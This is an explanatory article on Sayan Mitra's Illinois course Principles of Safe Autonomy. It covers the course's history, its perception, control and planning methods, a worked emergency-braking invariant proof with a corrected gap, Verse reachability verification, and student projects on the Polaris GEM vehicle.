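# Sayan Mitra's Principles of Safe Autonomy course at the University of Illinois

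## What the course teaches and how it developed

Principles of Safe Autonomy is a course at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign in which students build software for a self-driving vehicle and learn to reason about whether the vehicle is safe. The Department of Electrical and Computer Engineering offers it to undergraduates and graduate students as ECE 484. It covers the autonomy stack, the software that turns sensor readings into an estimate of the situation, then a plan, then steering and braking commands. Students first write parts of the stack in simulation, and some run their code on a real vehicle in the final project.

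Sayan Mitra, a professor in that department, developed the course with colleagues. His group studies the mathematics and algorithms of autonomous systems. Belser (2020) reported in *Autonomoustuff brings safety and autonomy innovation to classroom* that the group particularly studies decision and control software that stays reliable when a vehicle perceives its surroundings imperfectly. Mitra also wrote *Verifying Cyber-Physical Systems* (MIT Press, 2021), one of the course's two reference books.

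### From a temporary course to ECE 484

The course began in spring 2019 as CS 498 SM, a number the university reserves for new and developing subjects. The University of Illinois' *CS 498 SM* listing names Sibin Mohan and Mitra as the instructors. Machine learning was a large part of that first edition. The course home page, the University of Illinois' *Principles of Safe Autonomy* (2019), lists neural networks, support vector machines (an older method of training a computer to classify examples), path planning, particle filtering and "hybrid verification", which concerns systems that mix discrete decisions with continuous motion. Judging by the assignment titles in the archive menu of the University of Illinois' *Assignments Spring 2021* (2021), students began with an introductory assignment and then worked on lane detection, traffic signs, particle filters, reinforcement learning and planning.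 None of the titles mentions safety or verification.

In spring 2020 the course became ECE 498 SMA, with Katherine Driggs-Campbell and Joohyung Kim as Mitra's co-instructors. That edition added lab sections and the GEM, a small electric car. Its description, in the University of Illinois' *ECE 498 SMA*, includes a question that fits the whole course well: "What are the assumptions and what can be guaranteed by these modules?" The next question is how to combine the answers for single modules into an argument about the safety of the complete system. This is much harder, because a guarantee for the steering software is of little use if the camera software breaks the assumption behind it.

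The department's curriculum committee discussed the course on 27 April 2020, with Mitra and Driggs-Campbell present. According to the University of Illinois' *Curriculum Committee Minutes 2020 April 27* (2020), the committee approved a permanent number and recommended the course as an undergraduate software lab. The fall 2020 edition still used the old number and ran online because of the pandemic. By spring 2021, the course had become ECE 484.

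Mitra and Driggs-Campbell led the course from 2020 to spring 2022. The University of Illinois' *ECE 484* (2022) timetable lists Ujjal Bhowmik as the lecturer for fall 2022, and he led the course with Mitra in fall 2023. Driggs-Campbell taught it in spring 2024 and Bhowmik in fall 2024. The University of Illinois' *ECE 484 ONL* (2025) lists Huan Zhang as the instructor for fall 2025. Mitra lectured again in spring 2026. For fall 2026, the University of Illinois' *ECE 484* (2026) timetable lists Zhang for the campus lectures and labs and Mitra for two online sections, one of them for students in the online master's programme.

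Many people have contributed to the course, so a single assignment may not reflect Mitra's own view. The spring 2026 edition is the best guide to his emphasis because he gave the lectures himself, but much of its material is shared among instructors. The fall 2025 schedule, from Zhang's term, has nearly the same lecture titles in nearly the same order.

### Pillars and grades

In the opening lecture of *Principles of Safe Autonomy* on 20 January 2026, Mitra (2026) organised the subject around three pillars. Sensing, perception and state estimation turn raw sensor data into information about where the vehicle is and what surrounds it. Planning, decision-making and control compute actions from those estimates. Testing, evaluation and formal verification are ways of reasoning about correctness, uncertainty and failure. Formal verification means proving mathematically that every possible run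 of a model meets a requirement, or finding a run that does not. Mitra described machine learning as a "cross-cutting enabling tool" that serves all three pillars rather than a separate pillar.

In spring 2026, the programming assignments, called machine problems or MPs, counted for 35 percent of the grade, three midterm exams for 30, a team project for 25 and homework for 10, with no final exam, according to the University of Illinois' *Policies* (2026). The term before, the MPs counted for 45 percent and the midterms for 20, according to the University of Illinois' *Policies* (2025). Excluding the MPs, most of which students do in teams, the share of the grade that a student earns alone rose from 30 to 40 percent. The policies give no reason for the change. In both terms, students could use AI tools to write code but had to be able to explain whatever they submitted, and each MP demonstration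 included an oral exam of two or three questions.

### One car through the stack

A car that has to stay in its lane on a mapped road must first find the lane. Students train a neural network called ENet to mark which pixels of a camera image belong to lane lines, according to a copy of the spring 2025 handout for MP1, the University of Illinois' *HW1, MP1* (2025). A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts from images in which people have already marked the lines. A loss function measures how far the network's output is from those markings, and gradient descent repeatedly changes every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. This produces a network with a small average error on the training images, but the procedure doesn't bound the error on an image from a different road or in different light.

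The spring 2022 schedule lists perception lectures on image filters and edge detection. An edge-detection program computes how sharply brightness changes from pixel to pixel and marks the places where it changes abruptly. An engineer can inspect each step of such a program. By fall 2025, the perception lectures began with neural networks.

Camera geometry converts the marked pixels into positions on the road. In the standard pinhole model, a point X metres to the right of the camera, Y metres below it and Z metres ahead appears fX/Z pixels to the right of the image centre and fY/Z pixels below it, where f is the focal length in pixels. The intrinsic matrix contains f and the position of the image centre, and the extrinsic matrix gives the camera's position and direction on the car. A single image does not contain the distance Z, but if the road is flat and the camera is level, Y is the camera's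 height above the road, and Z can be calculated from how far the pixel is below the image centre.

Suppose the focal length f is 1,000 pixels and the camera is 1.5 metres above the road. A lane pixel 100 rows below the centre and 80 columns to the right is then 1,000 × 1.5 / 100 = 15 metres ahead of the camera and 1.2 metres to its right. An error of one row changes the distance by about 15 centimetres. For a pixel only 10 rows below the centre, which is 150 metres ahead, the same error changes the distance by 14 metres or more, and a gentle hill makes the calculation invalid. From several such points, the software computes the lane pose, which is the car's sideways offset from the lane centre and its angle to the lane. The University of Illinois' *Assignments* (2026) includes lane pose estimation in the title of MP1.

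#### Steering and stability

The next task is to bring the offset to zero by steering. A proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller computes the steering command from three terms, which are proportional to the offset, its integral over time, and its derivative, or rate of change. The proportional term turns the car back toward the centre. The derivative term damps that turn as the car approaches, and the integral term removes a persistent error, such as the drift from a badly aligned wheel.

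A simplified model shows why the damping matters. Let y be the offset, θ the car's angle to the lane and v its speed. For small angles y changes at the rate vθ. Let the controller set the turning rate to −Ky − Dy′, where y′ is the rate of change of y, K and D are the gains an engineer chooses, and the integral term is off. The offset then obeys

y″ + vDy′ + vKy = 0.

At v = 10 metres per second, with K = 0.1 and D = 0.2, the equation becomes y″ + 2y′ + y = 0. A car that starts half a metre off centre and parallel to the lane follows y(t) = 0.5(1 + t)exp(−t), and after five seconds it is 2 centimetres from the centre. With D = 0, the solution is y(t) = 0.5 cos t, so the car weaves from side to side indefinitely.

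Aleksandr Lyapunov's method, which the course teaches in its last control lecture, gives the same result without solving the equation. It requires finding a function that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else and never increasing as the system moves, like the energy of a pendulum with friction. Here V = y² + y′² works. With D = 0.2 its rate of change is −4y′², so V falls whenever the car is moving sideways. The car cannot stay off centre with zero sideways speed, because the controller would immediately steer it back, so the error must die out, a property called asymptotic stability. With D = 0, V stays constant. The weaving car is still stable in Lyapunov's weaker sense, in which a small initial error stays small, but its error never vanishes.

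The Hurwitz criterion is a shortcut for linear systems x′ = Ax: the error dies out exactly when every eigenvalue of A has a negative real part. In the University of Illinois' *HW2, MP2* (2025), students apply it to a matrix with rows (1, 2) and (−4, b). For b = −2 the eigenvalues are about −0.5 ± 2.4i and the system settles, while for b = 6 they are about 3.5 ± 1.3i and any disturbance grows. In another problem, students find which values of one feedback controller gain make the system asymptotically stable; the answer works out to anything above 1.5.

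In the programming half of the same assignment, MP2, students steer by pure pursuit instead of PID. The program picks a point on the path some distance ahead, the look-ahead distance l, and measures the angle α between the car's heading and the line to that point. With L for the distance between the front and rear axles, the steering angle is

δ = arctan(2L sin α / l).

For L = 2 metres, l = 8 metres and α = 0.1 radians, this comes to about 0.05 radians, or 3 degrees. Students have to choose the look-ahead distance; a longer one gives smoother steering but lets the car cut corners. They also write the speed controller. The handout suggests 12 metres per second on straights and 8 in turns. Students report how often acceleration exceeds 5 metres per second squared, the level at which passengers may feel discomfort.

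MP2's automatic grader scores a simulated car on safety and efficiency. The car starts from a random position and heading near the default start, up to half a metre to either side and about 6 degrees off. Safety is the share of waypoints the car reaches in order, with four simulated seconds allowed for each. Efficiency is finishing the track within 130 seconds. The handout puts safety first, but the formula gives it little priority, since a car that reaches every waypoint too slowly earns 18 of the 20 points, and so does a car that misses one waypoint in twenty. The three fastest groups get two extra points. Because the grader tests a run from only one random start, the result doesn't show what would happen from the other starts in the same range.

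#### Locating the car

Lane pose gives the car's distance from the lane centre but not its distance along the road, and the car needs both to follow a route. Odometry, which adds up the car's movements, drifts, and a single sensor reading may fit several places on the map. The filtering lectures therefore treat position as a probability distribution. A Bayes filter shifts and blurs this distribution each time the car moves, then multiplies it by the likelihood of the new sensor reading at each position. A histogram filter does this on a grid of cells. A Kalman filter keeps only a mean and a measure of spread, which is exact if the motion and the sensors are linear and the noise has a bell-shaped distribution.

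A particle filter represents the distribution as a set of guesses, called particles. The University of Chicago's *Particle Filter Localization Project* describes the usual cycle, in which the filter moves every particle as the robot has moved, weights each one by how well the sensor reading fits its position, draws a new set of particles in proportion to the weights, and updates the estimate.

One cycle might start with four particles at 10, 20, 30 and 40 metres along a road with a sign at the 50-metre mark. The car drives 5 metres, so the particles move to 15, 25, 35 and 45 (a real filter would also add a little random noise to each). The car's lidar, a laser range sensor, then measures 24 metres to the sign. The particles are 35, 25, 15 and 5 metres from the sign, so they differ from the reading by 11, 1, 9 and 19 metres. If sensor errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of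 5 metres, the weights, scaled to add up to one, are about 0.07, 0.77, 0.16 and 0.001. The weighted average position is 25.9 metres, close to the 26 metres calculated from the reading. Four random draws with these weights will typically give three copies of the particle at 25 metres and one of the particle at 35, and the noise in the next cycle spreads the copies out again.

Real filters use many more particles. A student of the course, ansh1113, ran 1,500 of them ten times a second in a simulator and reported in *Monte Carlo Localization for Indoor Robot Navigation* an average error below half a metre once the particles had converged. Drawing from the old particles cannot produce one in a region where none was left, as even the case of four particles shows, so a filter can converge on the wrong place. MP3 covered filtering and localization in spring 2022 (University of Illinois, 2022), and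 in spring 2026 students received MP3 shortly before the filtering lectures began.

#### Finding a path

Now a parked van blocks the lane, and the car needs a way around it. If the software divides the road into a grid, planning becomes a search through a graph. The A* algorithm computes f(n) = g(n) + h(n) for each cell n that it has reached but not yet explored, where g is the cost of the path so far and h is an estimate of the remaining cost, such as the straight-line distance to the goal. It then explores the cell with the smallest f. A* therefore explores a cell with g = 4 and h = 5 (f = 9) before one with g = 2 and h = 9 (f = 11), although the second has the smaller g.

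If h never overestimates, the first path that A* completes has the lowest possible cost. If A* were about to accept a path with a higher cost, some cell on the best path would still be waiting, with an f no greater than the best path's cost, and A* would have had to explore that cell first. This guarantee holds for the grid, but a car cannot jump sideways from cell to cell, so Hybrid A* extends paths only with movements that the car can make.

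A rapidly exploring random tree, or RRT, needs no grid. The program picks a random point, finds the nearest point already in its tree, and extends the tree a short step toward the random point if the step hits no obstacle. It repeats this until a branch reaches the goal. The method is probabilistically complete, meaning that if a path exists with some clearance from obstacles, the chance of finding one approaches certainty as the number of samples grows. Failing to find a path within a minute does not prove that none exists, and the first path found is often crooked. The course then covers RRG, a variant that keeps extra connections between points so that the best path in its graph approaches an optimal one as samples accumulate.

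### Safety moves to the front

The order of topics has changed. In Belser's article of 7 August 2020, Driggs-Campbell described a course that began with perception, moved on to decision-making and control, and introduced verification last. The fall 2020 schedule (University of Illinois, 2020) instead opens on 24 August with an introduction to safety and the example of automatic emergency braking, followed two days later by requirements, counter-examples and inductive proofs. The first assignment, on the safety of emergency braking, came out the same week. A teaching assistant's page, *Teaching Assistant for ECE 498SM* (2020), mentions building an introductory MP on simulation, safety, control and perception in the summer of 2020. The change therefore very likely dates from that summer, with Belser's article describing the previous edition. None of these documents gives a reason for the change.

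For a while, the course covered safety at both the beginning and the end. In November 2020, students returned to safety standards and to verification with satisfiability solvers, programs that search for values that make a logical formula true. If the formula describes a violation of the requirement and no such values exist, the requirement holds. The spring 2021 schedule also lists formal guarantees and testing again in April (University of Illinois, 2021). The later safety block was gone by spring 2022 and is also absent from the spring 2026 schedule. Of the 18 numbered topic lectures in *Lectures* (University of Illinois, 2026), three cover safety and verification, eight cover perception and filtering, and seven cover control and planning.

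Verification now comes first, but it takes up less of the timetable than either of the other pillars, and students learn it before the perception and control methods they might apply it to. The main example in the opening lectures is still the one from August 2020, a car that must brake before it hits whatever is in front of it.

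## Proving that an emergency brake prevents a collision

Before showing students a proof, Mitra argues in the opening lecture that test driving alone cannot establish safety. The chance of a fatal accident in one hour of human driving is about 10⁻⁶. If society will accept driverless cars only when they are a thousand times safer, at 10⁻⁹ per hour, then demonstrating that rate would take on the order of 10⁹ hours of driving, or 30 billion miles at 30 miles per hour. Any change to the software would require repeating the tests.

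Mitra takes the figures from *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), a paper from the driver-assistance company Mobileye. The target of 10⁻⁹ is a judgement, which the paper bases on the fatality rate of air bags and on aviation standards. The paper gives the same figure for the chance that an aircraft's wing detaches in mid-air. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that simulated miles don't solve the problem either, because a simulator that predicts one driving program's accident rate very accurately may still not model how people react to an odd manoeuvre that only the next version makes.

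### What fleet data can establish

Driverless fleets have since driven far enough to test part of this argument. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research organisation, compared Waymo's driverless taxis with human drivers in the same four urban areas between 2021 and 2024. The taxis drove about 50 million miles and had 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. They had 81 percent fewer crashes with injuries, although part of that difference comes from taxis driving empty.

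The full study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), counts 64 police-reportable crashes. Human drivers would have had about 200 over the same distance, and chance cannot plausibly explain so large a difference. So counting crashes over many miles does work for ordinary crashes, at least for one company's cars on the roads they used, which did not include freeways.

Deaths are much harder to compare because they are so rare. The study found no fatal crash involving a driverless car. Human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 1.1 per 50 million miles. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would therefore have about a one-in-three chance of having no fatal crashes over 50 million miles.

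The statistical rule of three gives the mileage that would be enough. If n hours pass without a death, one can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 3/n per hour, because a fleet with a rate of 3/n would have only about a 5 percent chance of getting through n hours without a death. The factor of three is needed because a car with accident rate p has at least a 13 percent chance of completing 1/p hours without an accident, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove. For very small p the chance is about 37 percent, so the lecture's 30 billion miles are too few.

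At 30 miles per hour, showing that a car is no deadlier than the lecture's human driver takes about 90 million miles without a death, or about 136 million using the human record from the IIHS study. A large fleet can drive that far. Waymo's taxis covered about 39 million driverless miles in their three largest cities in 2024. The 10⁻⁹ target needs about 90 billion miles, which would take more than 2,000 years at the 2024 pace and is still a long way off even though the fleet is growing quickly.

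Restarting the count after every software change seems too strict, because engineers can learn something about a new version from how earlier ones drove. Teoh and colleagues pooled data from several years of driving, during which Waymo kept developing its system, and earlier studies had found similar reductions, of 55 and 64 percent. Such a record makes it less likely that a new version is much worse, but cannot rule it out. The record also comes from cars already on public roads, and engineers would like to find dangerous faults before the cars get there.

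### Automata and invariants

Testing also examines only one run at a time, a limit that more mileage doesn't remove. Verification covers every possible run, which requires a mathematical model of the system. Mitra uses an automaton, which consists of a set of states Q, a set of starting states Q₀, and a set D of allowed steps from one state to another. An execution is a sequence of states that begins in Q₀ and moves from each state to the next by a step in D. A traffic light, for example, has the states green, yellow and red, and starts at green. Its only execution repeats green, yellow, red endlessly.

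A system meets a safety requirement if no execution reaches a given set of unsafe states, such as those in which two cars touch. "The car eventually catches up with the one ahead" is instead a liveness requirement. No finite execution can violate it, because the car might still catch up later.

Testing may not settle whether even a very simple automaton always behaves as expected. One example repeatedly updates a positive whole number, halving it if it is even and otherwise multiplying it by three and adding one. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The Collatz conjecture holds that every starting number eventually reaches 1. When Mitra gave the lecture in January 2026, tests of starting numbers up to 2⁷⁰ had found no counterexample, but nobody had proved or disproved the conjecture.

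A car's position and speed are real numbers, so it has infinitely many possible states, and it helps to work with sets of them. Post(S) is the set of all states reachable in one step from a set S. Applying Post repeatedly to Q₀ gives the reachable states, and the system is safe if none of them is unsafe. An invariant is any set that contains all the reachable states. It may also contain unreachable states, but it proves safety as long as it contains no unsafe state.

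An inductive invariant I is one that passes two checks:

- every starting state is in I;
- every step from a state in I leads to a state in I, or Post(I) ⊆ I.

The first state of any execution is then in I, and whenever one state is in I, so is the next. By induction, every state of the execution is in I, so the two checks prove what would otherwise take infinitely many test runs to show.

Finding a suitable set is difficult. For a braking car, the obvious candidate is "the gap is greater than zero". This fails the second check, because a car one metre from an obstacle and moving at 20 metres per second is in the set but leaves it on the next step. The real system may never reach that state, but the candidate includes it because it doesn't limit speed according to distance.

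### The braking proof

Mitra adds the missing information with a timer. Let x₁ be the car's position, x₂ the position of the obstacle, v the car's speed, a its braking deceleration and d the distance at which it senses the obstacle. The lecture allows the obstacle to be a moving car. Mitra (2026), in *Course Reader Principles of Safe Autonomy (ECE484)*, takes it to be stationary for the proof, and the calculations below do the same. In each one-second step, the model does the following:

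1. If x₂ − x₁ is at most d and v is at least a, it reduces v by a and adds 1 to the timer.
2. If x₂ − x₁ is at most d and v is less than a, it sets v to 0.
3. If x₂ − x₁ is greater than d, it leaves v alone.
4. It then moves the car forward by v.

The timer has no effect on the car and is there only for the proof. With v₀ for the initial speed, the proposed invariant is

timer + v/a ≤ v₀/a.

At the start, the timer is 0 and v is v₀, so the two sides are equal. A braking step adds 1 to the timer and subtracts 1 from v/a, which leaves the sum unchanged. Setting a small remaining speed to zero can only lower the sum, and a step without braking changes neither term. The invariant is therefore inductive. Since v is never negative, the timer never exceeds v₀/a.

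This limits the braking distance. The car brakes for at most v₀/a steps and never moves faster than v₀, so it travels at most v₀²/a after it senses the obstacle. The lecture concludes that there is no collision if

initial gap > d > v₀²/a.

Consider a car that starts 90 metres from the obstacle at 20 metres per second, brakes at 5 metres per second squared and senses obstacles at 81 metres. Here v₀²/a is 80 metres, so the condition holds.

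| Time (s) | Speed in that step (m/s) | Gap afterwards (m) | Timer | Timer + v/a |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 20 | 90 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 20 | 70 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 15 | 55 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 10 | 45 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 40 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 40 | 4 | 4 |

The car stops with 40 metres left. It needed only 30 metres to brake, but the bound in the proof is 80 because it is calculated as if the car kept its initial speed throughout braking. This makes the bound crude but easy to prove. The same argument covers brakes whose strength varies, provided a is the weakest deceleration they can deliver.

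### The missing step

The last part of the lecture's proof wrongly assumes that the gap is greater than d when the car detects the obstacle. The car detects the obstacle because the gap has fallen to d or less. In the table, this happens at 70 metres, not at 81. The model checks the gap only once per step, so the car may already have travelled up to v₀ metres past the point where sensing should have begun.

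This usually goes unnoticed because the crude bound has enough slack, but it matters for a slow car with strong brakes. Suppose the initial speed is 4 metres per second, the deceleration is 8 metres per second squared, the sensing distance is 3 metres and the initial gap is 3.5 metres. Then v₀²/a is 2 metres, and the lecture's condition holds because 3.5 > 3 > 2. The obstacle is out of range in the first step, so the car keeps its speed, travels 4 metres and ends up half a metre beyond the obstacle's position.

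Requiring d > v₀ + v₀²/a repairs the proof. Just before detection, the gap is greater than d. One step later it is greater than d − v₀, and the new condition makes d − v₀ greater than the longest possible braking distance. The car in the counterexample would need a sensing distance of more than 6 metres. The new condition is sufficient but not necessary, because it requires more than 100 metres in the earlier example, where 81 was enough.

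The course material comes close to this repair. In the reader, Mitra asks what happens if the car is so fast that it crosses the whole gap in one step, but the final condition there doesn't cover that case. In a later lane-keeping example, the car stops when the gap falls to the required minimum plus the distance it can travel in one step, which the braking condition leaves out.

The practical consequences are small. With a stationary obstacle, the lecture's condition can fail only if v₀ is less than a, so that the car can stop within a single step. If the control loop ran 20 times a second instead of once, the condition could fail for a car with the same brakes only below 0.4 metres per second. The lecture also lists the timing of the control loop, friction, uncertain sensing and the behaviour of the car ahead as missing from the model. Still, a proof has to cover every case that its stated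 conditions allow, and this one doesn't. The error is easy to miss on a slide, but a program that computed Post for these numbers would find the collision on the first step.

### Automating the search

Students use such a program in MP0, the first programming assignment. The fall 2020 version was on emergency braking, and *fall 2020 assignments* (2020) lists one group's video of a vehicle stopping in front of a pedestrian. In the spring 2026 version, titled "Safety, reachability and invariance" on the University of Illinois assignment page, students use Verse, a Python library from Mitra's group, to verify that drones avoid colliding with each other.

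A Verse user writes each vehicle's decisions as ordinary Python "if" statements and supplies a simulator for its motion. The safety requirement is an "assert" statement, for example that no other drone is very close. *Verse* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) describes two drones on three figure-eight tracks, one above another. A drone that gets too close to another on its own track moves to the track above or below. When the conditions for both moves hold, Verse follows both. It found four branches in this scenario and proved three safe. In the fourth, the blue drone moved down to avoid the red one and broke the separation requirement.

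The calculation starts with a box containing all the permitted starting positions and speeds. Verse computes a new box that covers everywhere the vehicles could be after a short time, checks it against the assertions, and starts a new branch wherever a decision could change a vehicle's behaviour. With a black-box simulator, Verse uses sample runs to estimate how far neighbouring paths can spread apart. The 2023 paper calls these methods statistical. Unlike the braking proof, their results depend on those estimates.

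Mitra's *Safety Verification* lists three limitations of this kind of analysis: termination, scalability and conservativeness. The analysis may not terminate because the set of reachable states may keep growing forever. Verse avoids this by stopping at a time the user chooses, which is 40 seconds in the drone script. Its result doesn't cover later times, whereas an inductive invariant covers executions of any length.

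Scaling to more vehicles is hard because each one multiplies the possible combinations of behaviour. Li, Braught and colleagues (2026) tested Verse on a line of cars that could each be cruising, braking or stopped, which gives 81 combinations for four cars. Verse examined only the 11 that could arise. It also handled a seven-car scenario in 90 seconds on a laptop. But the running time depends heavily on the method for computing the boxes. One three-car scenario took 41 seconds with one method and 33 minutes with another, whose looser boxes led to 49 combinations instead of 7.

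Conservativeness means that the boxes include states the system can never reach. Suppose a car can only be at 10 metres doing 5 metres per second, or at 20 metres doing 10. A box around both states also includes being at 20 metres doing 5. Extra states like this one can fall in the unsafe set and cause a false alarm.

In the line of braking cars, the true smallest gap was about 12 metres, but Verse could guarantee only 11.1 metres with two cars, 7.7 with three and 4.3 with four, because uncertainty about when each car would brake carried over to the car behind it. Verse still proved the required gap of 1 metre, but it would have raised a false alarm for four cars if the requirement had been 5 metres. Another tool, JuliaReach, guaranteed about 11.9 metres in every case but took 21 to 42 times as long.

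Including control-loop timing in the model can also make the boxes looser. Li and colleagues modelled a controller that reads its sensor 100 times a second. After one second, the box was 1.2 times as wide as the starting box when the readings were handled inside the simulator, but 105 times as wide when each reading was a separate step of the automaton. Reasoning about the exact moment of sensing, as the braking example requires, may therefore give a much less useful answer.

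Mitra hopes that every code change by an emergency-braking engineer will one day come with a proof that the car keeps its distance. A computer can rerun a proof whenever the code changes, which would address the problem, raised in the lecture, of repeating billions of miles of tests. Verse is a step in that direction, but in MP0 the proof still concerns a small model that students can run on their own computers.

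### From the model to the car

Mitra writes in the course reader that a proof about a model proves nothing about the real system, because the two may differ. The proof can still serve as evidence that the system is safe and explain why, and engineers can submit such proofs for certification under safety standards such as DO-178C, which covers aircraft software. In the braking example, a wet road may halve the deceleration, or the camera may miss the obstacle. Either would break the guarantee even if the algebra is correct.

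The course reader suggests that the most important benefit may be identifying the assumptions under which a system can be expected to be safe. Engineers can use these assumptions to define an operating design domain, the conditions in which the vehicle is meant to work safely. Li and colleagues used Verse to prove that three cars were safe on straight lanes. When they changed one line of code to put the same cars on a curved road, Verse reported a possible collision after a lane change. The earlier proof was still correct for straight lanes but did not apply to the curved road.

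The repaired braking condition can set a speed limit in the same way. With one-second steps, a sensing distance of 81 metres and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, it guarantees safety up to about 17.7 metres per second, or 64 kilometres per hour. If a wet road halves the deceleration, the limit falls to about 13 metres per second, or 47 kilometres per hour. These limits follow from the proof, but engineers still have to measure the deceleration and sensing distance on the actual car.

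## Student projects on a full-size electric car

Students could make such measurements on a Polaris GEM e2, a street-legal electric two-seater. Its top speed is 25 miles per hour, or about 11 metres per second, according to AutonomouStuff's *NEV Platform*. AutonomouStuff, a company that equips vehicles for autonomy research, lent the car to the university's engineering college in spring 2019. Holloway reported in *AutonomouStuff, Center for Autonomy partner in use of autonomous vehicle Polaris GEM* (2019) that Mitra planned to use it in his spring 2020 course.

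In Belser's 2020 article, Mitra said that running algorithms on the GEM helps his group understand and formulate research problems, and that working with an actual vehicle is "incredibly exciting" for students. He wanted them to take each idea from mathematics to an algorithm, then to a simulation and finally to the car. Driggs-Campbell hoped students would learn how complex a complete system is and how its parts can work against each other if combined badly. Neither presented test drives as a way to establish that the software is safe, which is consistent with Mitra's opening lecture, where he argued against relying on test driving.

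The University of Illinois' *Projects* (2026) lists four tracks that teams could choose from in spring 2026: the GEM, a one-tenth-scale racing car called F1Tenth, a small Crazyflie drone, and a racing simulator called GRAIC. The university's course description includes laboratory work on the GEM, but for students on the other tracks, this may only mean the field trip that Mitra scheduled for February.

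### The car, its software and its crew

The car's equipment has changed over the years. In *Online Monitoring for Safe Pedestrian-Vehicle Interactions* (2019), Du, Huang and colleagues used a GEM with a lidar, a radar, satellite positioning, inertial sensors and one forward-facing camera. In spring 2026, the student project site *Project Matrix* listed a newer lidar and a stereo camera, which estimates depth by comparing two views. The students' software runs on an onboard computer with an Intel Xeon processor and an Nvidia RTX A4000 graphics card. A drive-by-wire system turns the software's commands into steering, acceleration and braking.

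Teams can start with the University of Illinois' *GEM Workspace and Starter Code*, though they don't have to use it. It includes a neural network that detects lanes and a PID controller that follows them. It also includes a pure pursuit controller and the Stanley controller, which steers according to the car's heading error and its distance from the path. Neither of these is connected to the lane detector, so a team that prefers one of them has to connect it. For work away from the car, the University of Illinois' *Polaris GEM e2 Simulator* models the vehicle and a track at its base. The simulator began as a personal research project in fall 2019.

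The car is based in the High Bay, a workspace in the University of Illinois' Research Park that dates from early 2020, according to Arp (2021). The university's *Vehicle Safety Procedures* require three people to operate the car. A safety driver sits at the wheel, ready to take over. A lookout stands outside, checks that the path is clear and shouts "STOP" at any sign of danger. An experimenter runs the test. Braking or turning the steering wheel disengages the computer. The emergency buttons also disengage it but don't necessarily stop the car, so the driver still has to brake.

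The Center for Autonomy's *Highbay and Vehicle Safety Procedures* states the division of roles as an "Invariant": safety driver ≠ safety lookout ≠ experimenter. Read strictly, this would let the driver also serve as the experimenter, because the formula never compares those two roles, though it is clearly meant to keep all three separate. It is more worrying that the centre's and the university's rules use opposite calls. In the centre's version, the driver shouts "CLEAR" to request a check and the lookout answers "READY", while the university's version reverses the two words. Crew members trained on different versions could mistake a request for an answer.

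The two versions also differ on where the car may drive. The centre's rules allow it only inside the High Bay, while the university's allow it only in the back lot, after cones have closed the lot to other vehicles and pedestrians. Both versions require training. A lookout needs about an hour, possibly in a group, and a safety driver needs an hour or more alone with an instructor and the car. The centre also asks for a written report of any near miss that could have caused injury or damage, on a "no-blame" basis and anonymously if the reporter prefers.

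With these precautions, students can test software that nobody has proved safe. The human driver is responsible for preventing a crash if the software fails.

### The Robotaxi Summon task

In spring 2026, GEM teams had to program a car to come when called by phone, a task set out in the University of Illinois' *Robotaxi Summon (GEM)*. The course's phone app sends a GPS position, and the car must leave its parking spot, choose which way to enter the lane, and follow the lane to the target. It must stop for stop signs and traffic cones, continue by itself once an obstacle is gone, and halt within 2 metres of the target. Ordinary satellite positioning can be off by several metres, so the 2-metre limit also tests how accurately the car estimates its own position.

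Teams first set up the simulator, then develop and test every module there before moving to the car. Their first milestone on the real vehicle is lane following alone. They next add the exit from one parking spot, then test the complete system from all the starting spots, with signs and cones in place. The semester ends with a public demonstration and a project website. Teams can earn bonus points for harder behaviour, such as driving around an obstacle without leaving the drivable area.

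This order makes faults easier to find. If the car drifts out of its lane during the first road test, the parking software cannot be the cause. The order also leaves the interactions between modules, which Driggs-Campbell wanted students to learn about, until late in the semester.

### Finding the lane with one camera

An earlier team of four drove the GEM using only its stereo camera, partly to avoid the cost of lidar. The students found lanes with YOLOPv2, a neural network that marks lanes and other road features in an image. The network was sensitive enough to mark areas that weren't lane lines, so they combined its output with two simpler filters. One detects edges in an image that has been slightly blurred to suppress noise. The other picks out white markings after evening out the contrast between sunlit and shaded road.

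Combining the three methods helps because they make different mistakes. For example, the edge detector may pick up the outline of a shadow, but the colour filter rejects it because it isn't white. However, if the software keeps only the pixels on which the methods agree, it may lose a worn line that the network finds but the colour filter misses.

The software then converts the image into a view from above, in which the two lane lines no longer converge. It cuts this view into horizontal strips and looks for the densest group of marked pixels in the left and right halves of each strip. For example, if these groups are 1.5 metres to the left of the car and 2.1 metres to the right, the lane centre is 0.3 metres to the right. The software smooths the positions from all the strips with a second-order polynomial, a curve with one bend. It then divides the midline into four equal segments, which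 gives five waypoints, and steers toward one of them by pure pursuit.

A PID controller sets the speed, and a second network, YOLOv8, detects stop signs, pedestrians and the cones around road works. The students reported that the car followed a full track in simulation and in reality, stopped for signs and pedestrians, and adjusted its path around a work zone. They did not report the number of runs, missed detections or lane departures, so it's impossible to tell how reliable the system was.

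### Planning with costs and constraints

The Matrix team, which took on Robotaxi Summon in spring 2026, chose model predictive control (MPC). The program predicts where the car could go over the next few seconds, finds the cheapest plan that satisfies a list of constraints, and carries out only the first command of that plan. It then takes new measurements and starts again. *Project Matrix* defines the cost of a plan with N steps as

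Σ (‖xₖ − rₖ‖²_Q + ‖uₖ‖²_R + ‖Δuₖ‖²_S) + ‖x_N − x_goal‖²_P,

where the sum runs from k = 0 to N − 1. Here xₖ is the car's predicted state at step k, including its position, speed and heading. The reference rₖ is the state the car should have at that step, based on the lane centre. The command uₖ covers steering and acceleration, and Δuₖ is its change from one step to the next. The last term penalises ending far from the target.

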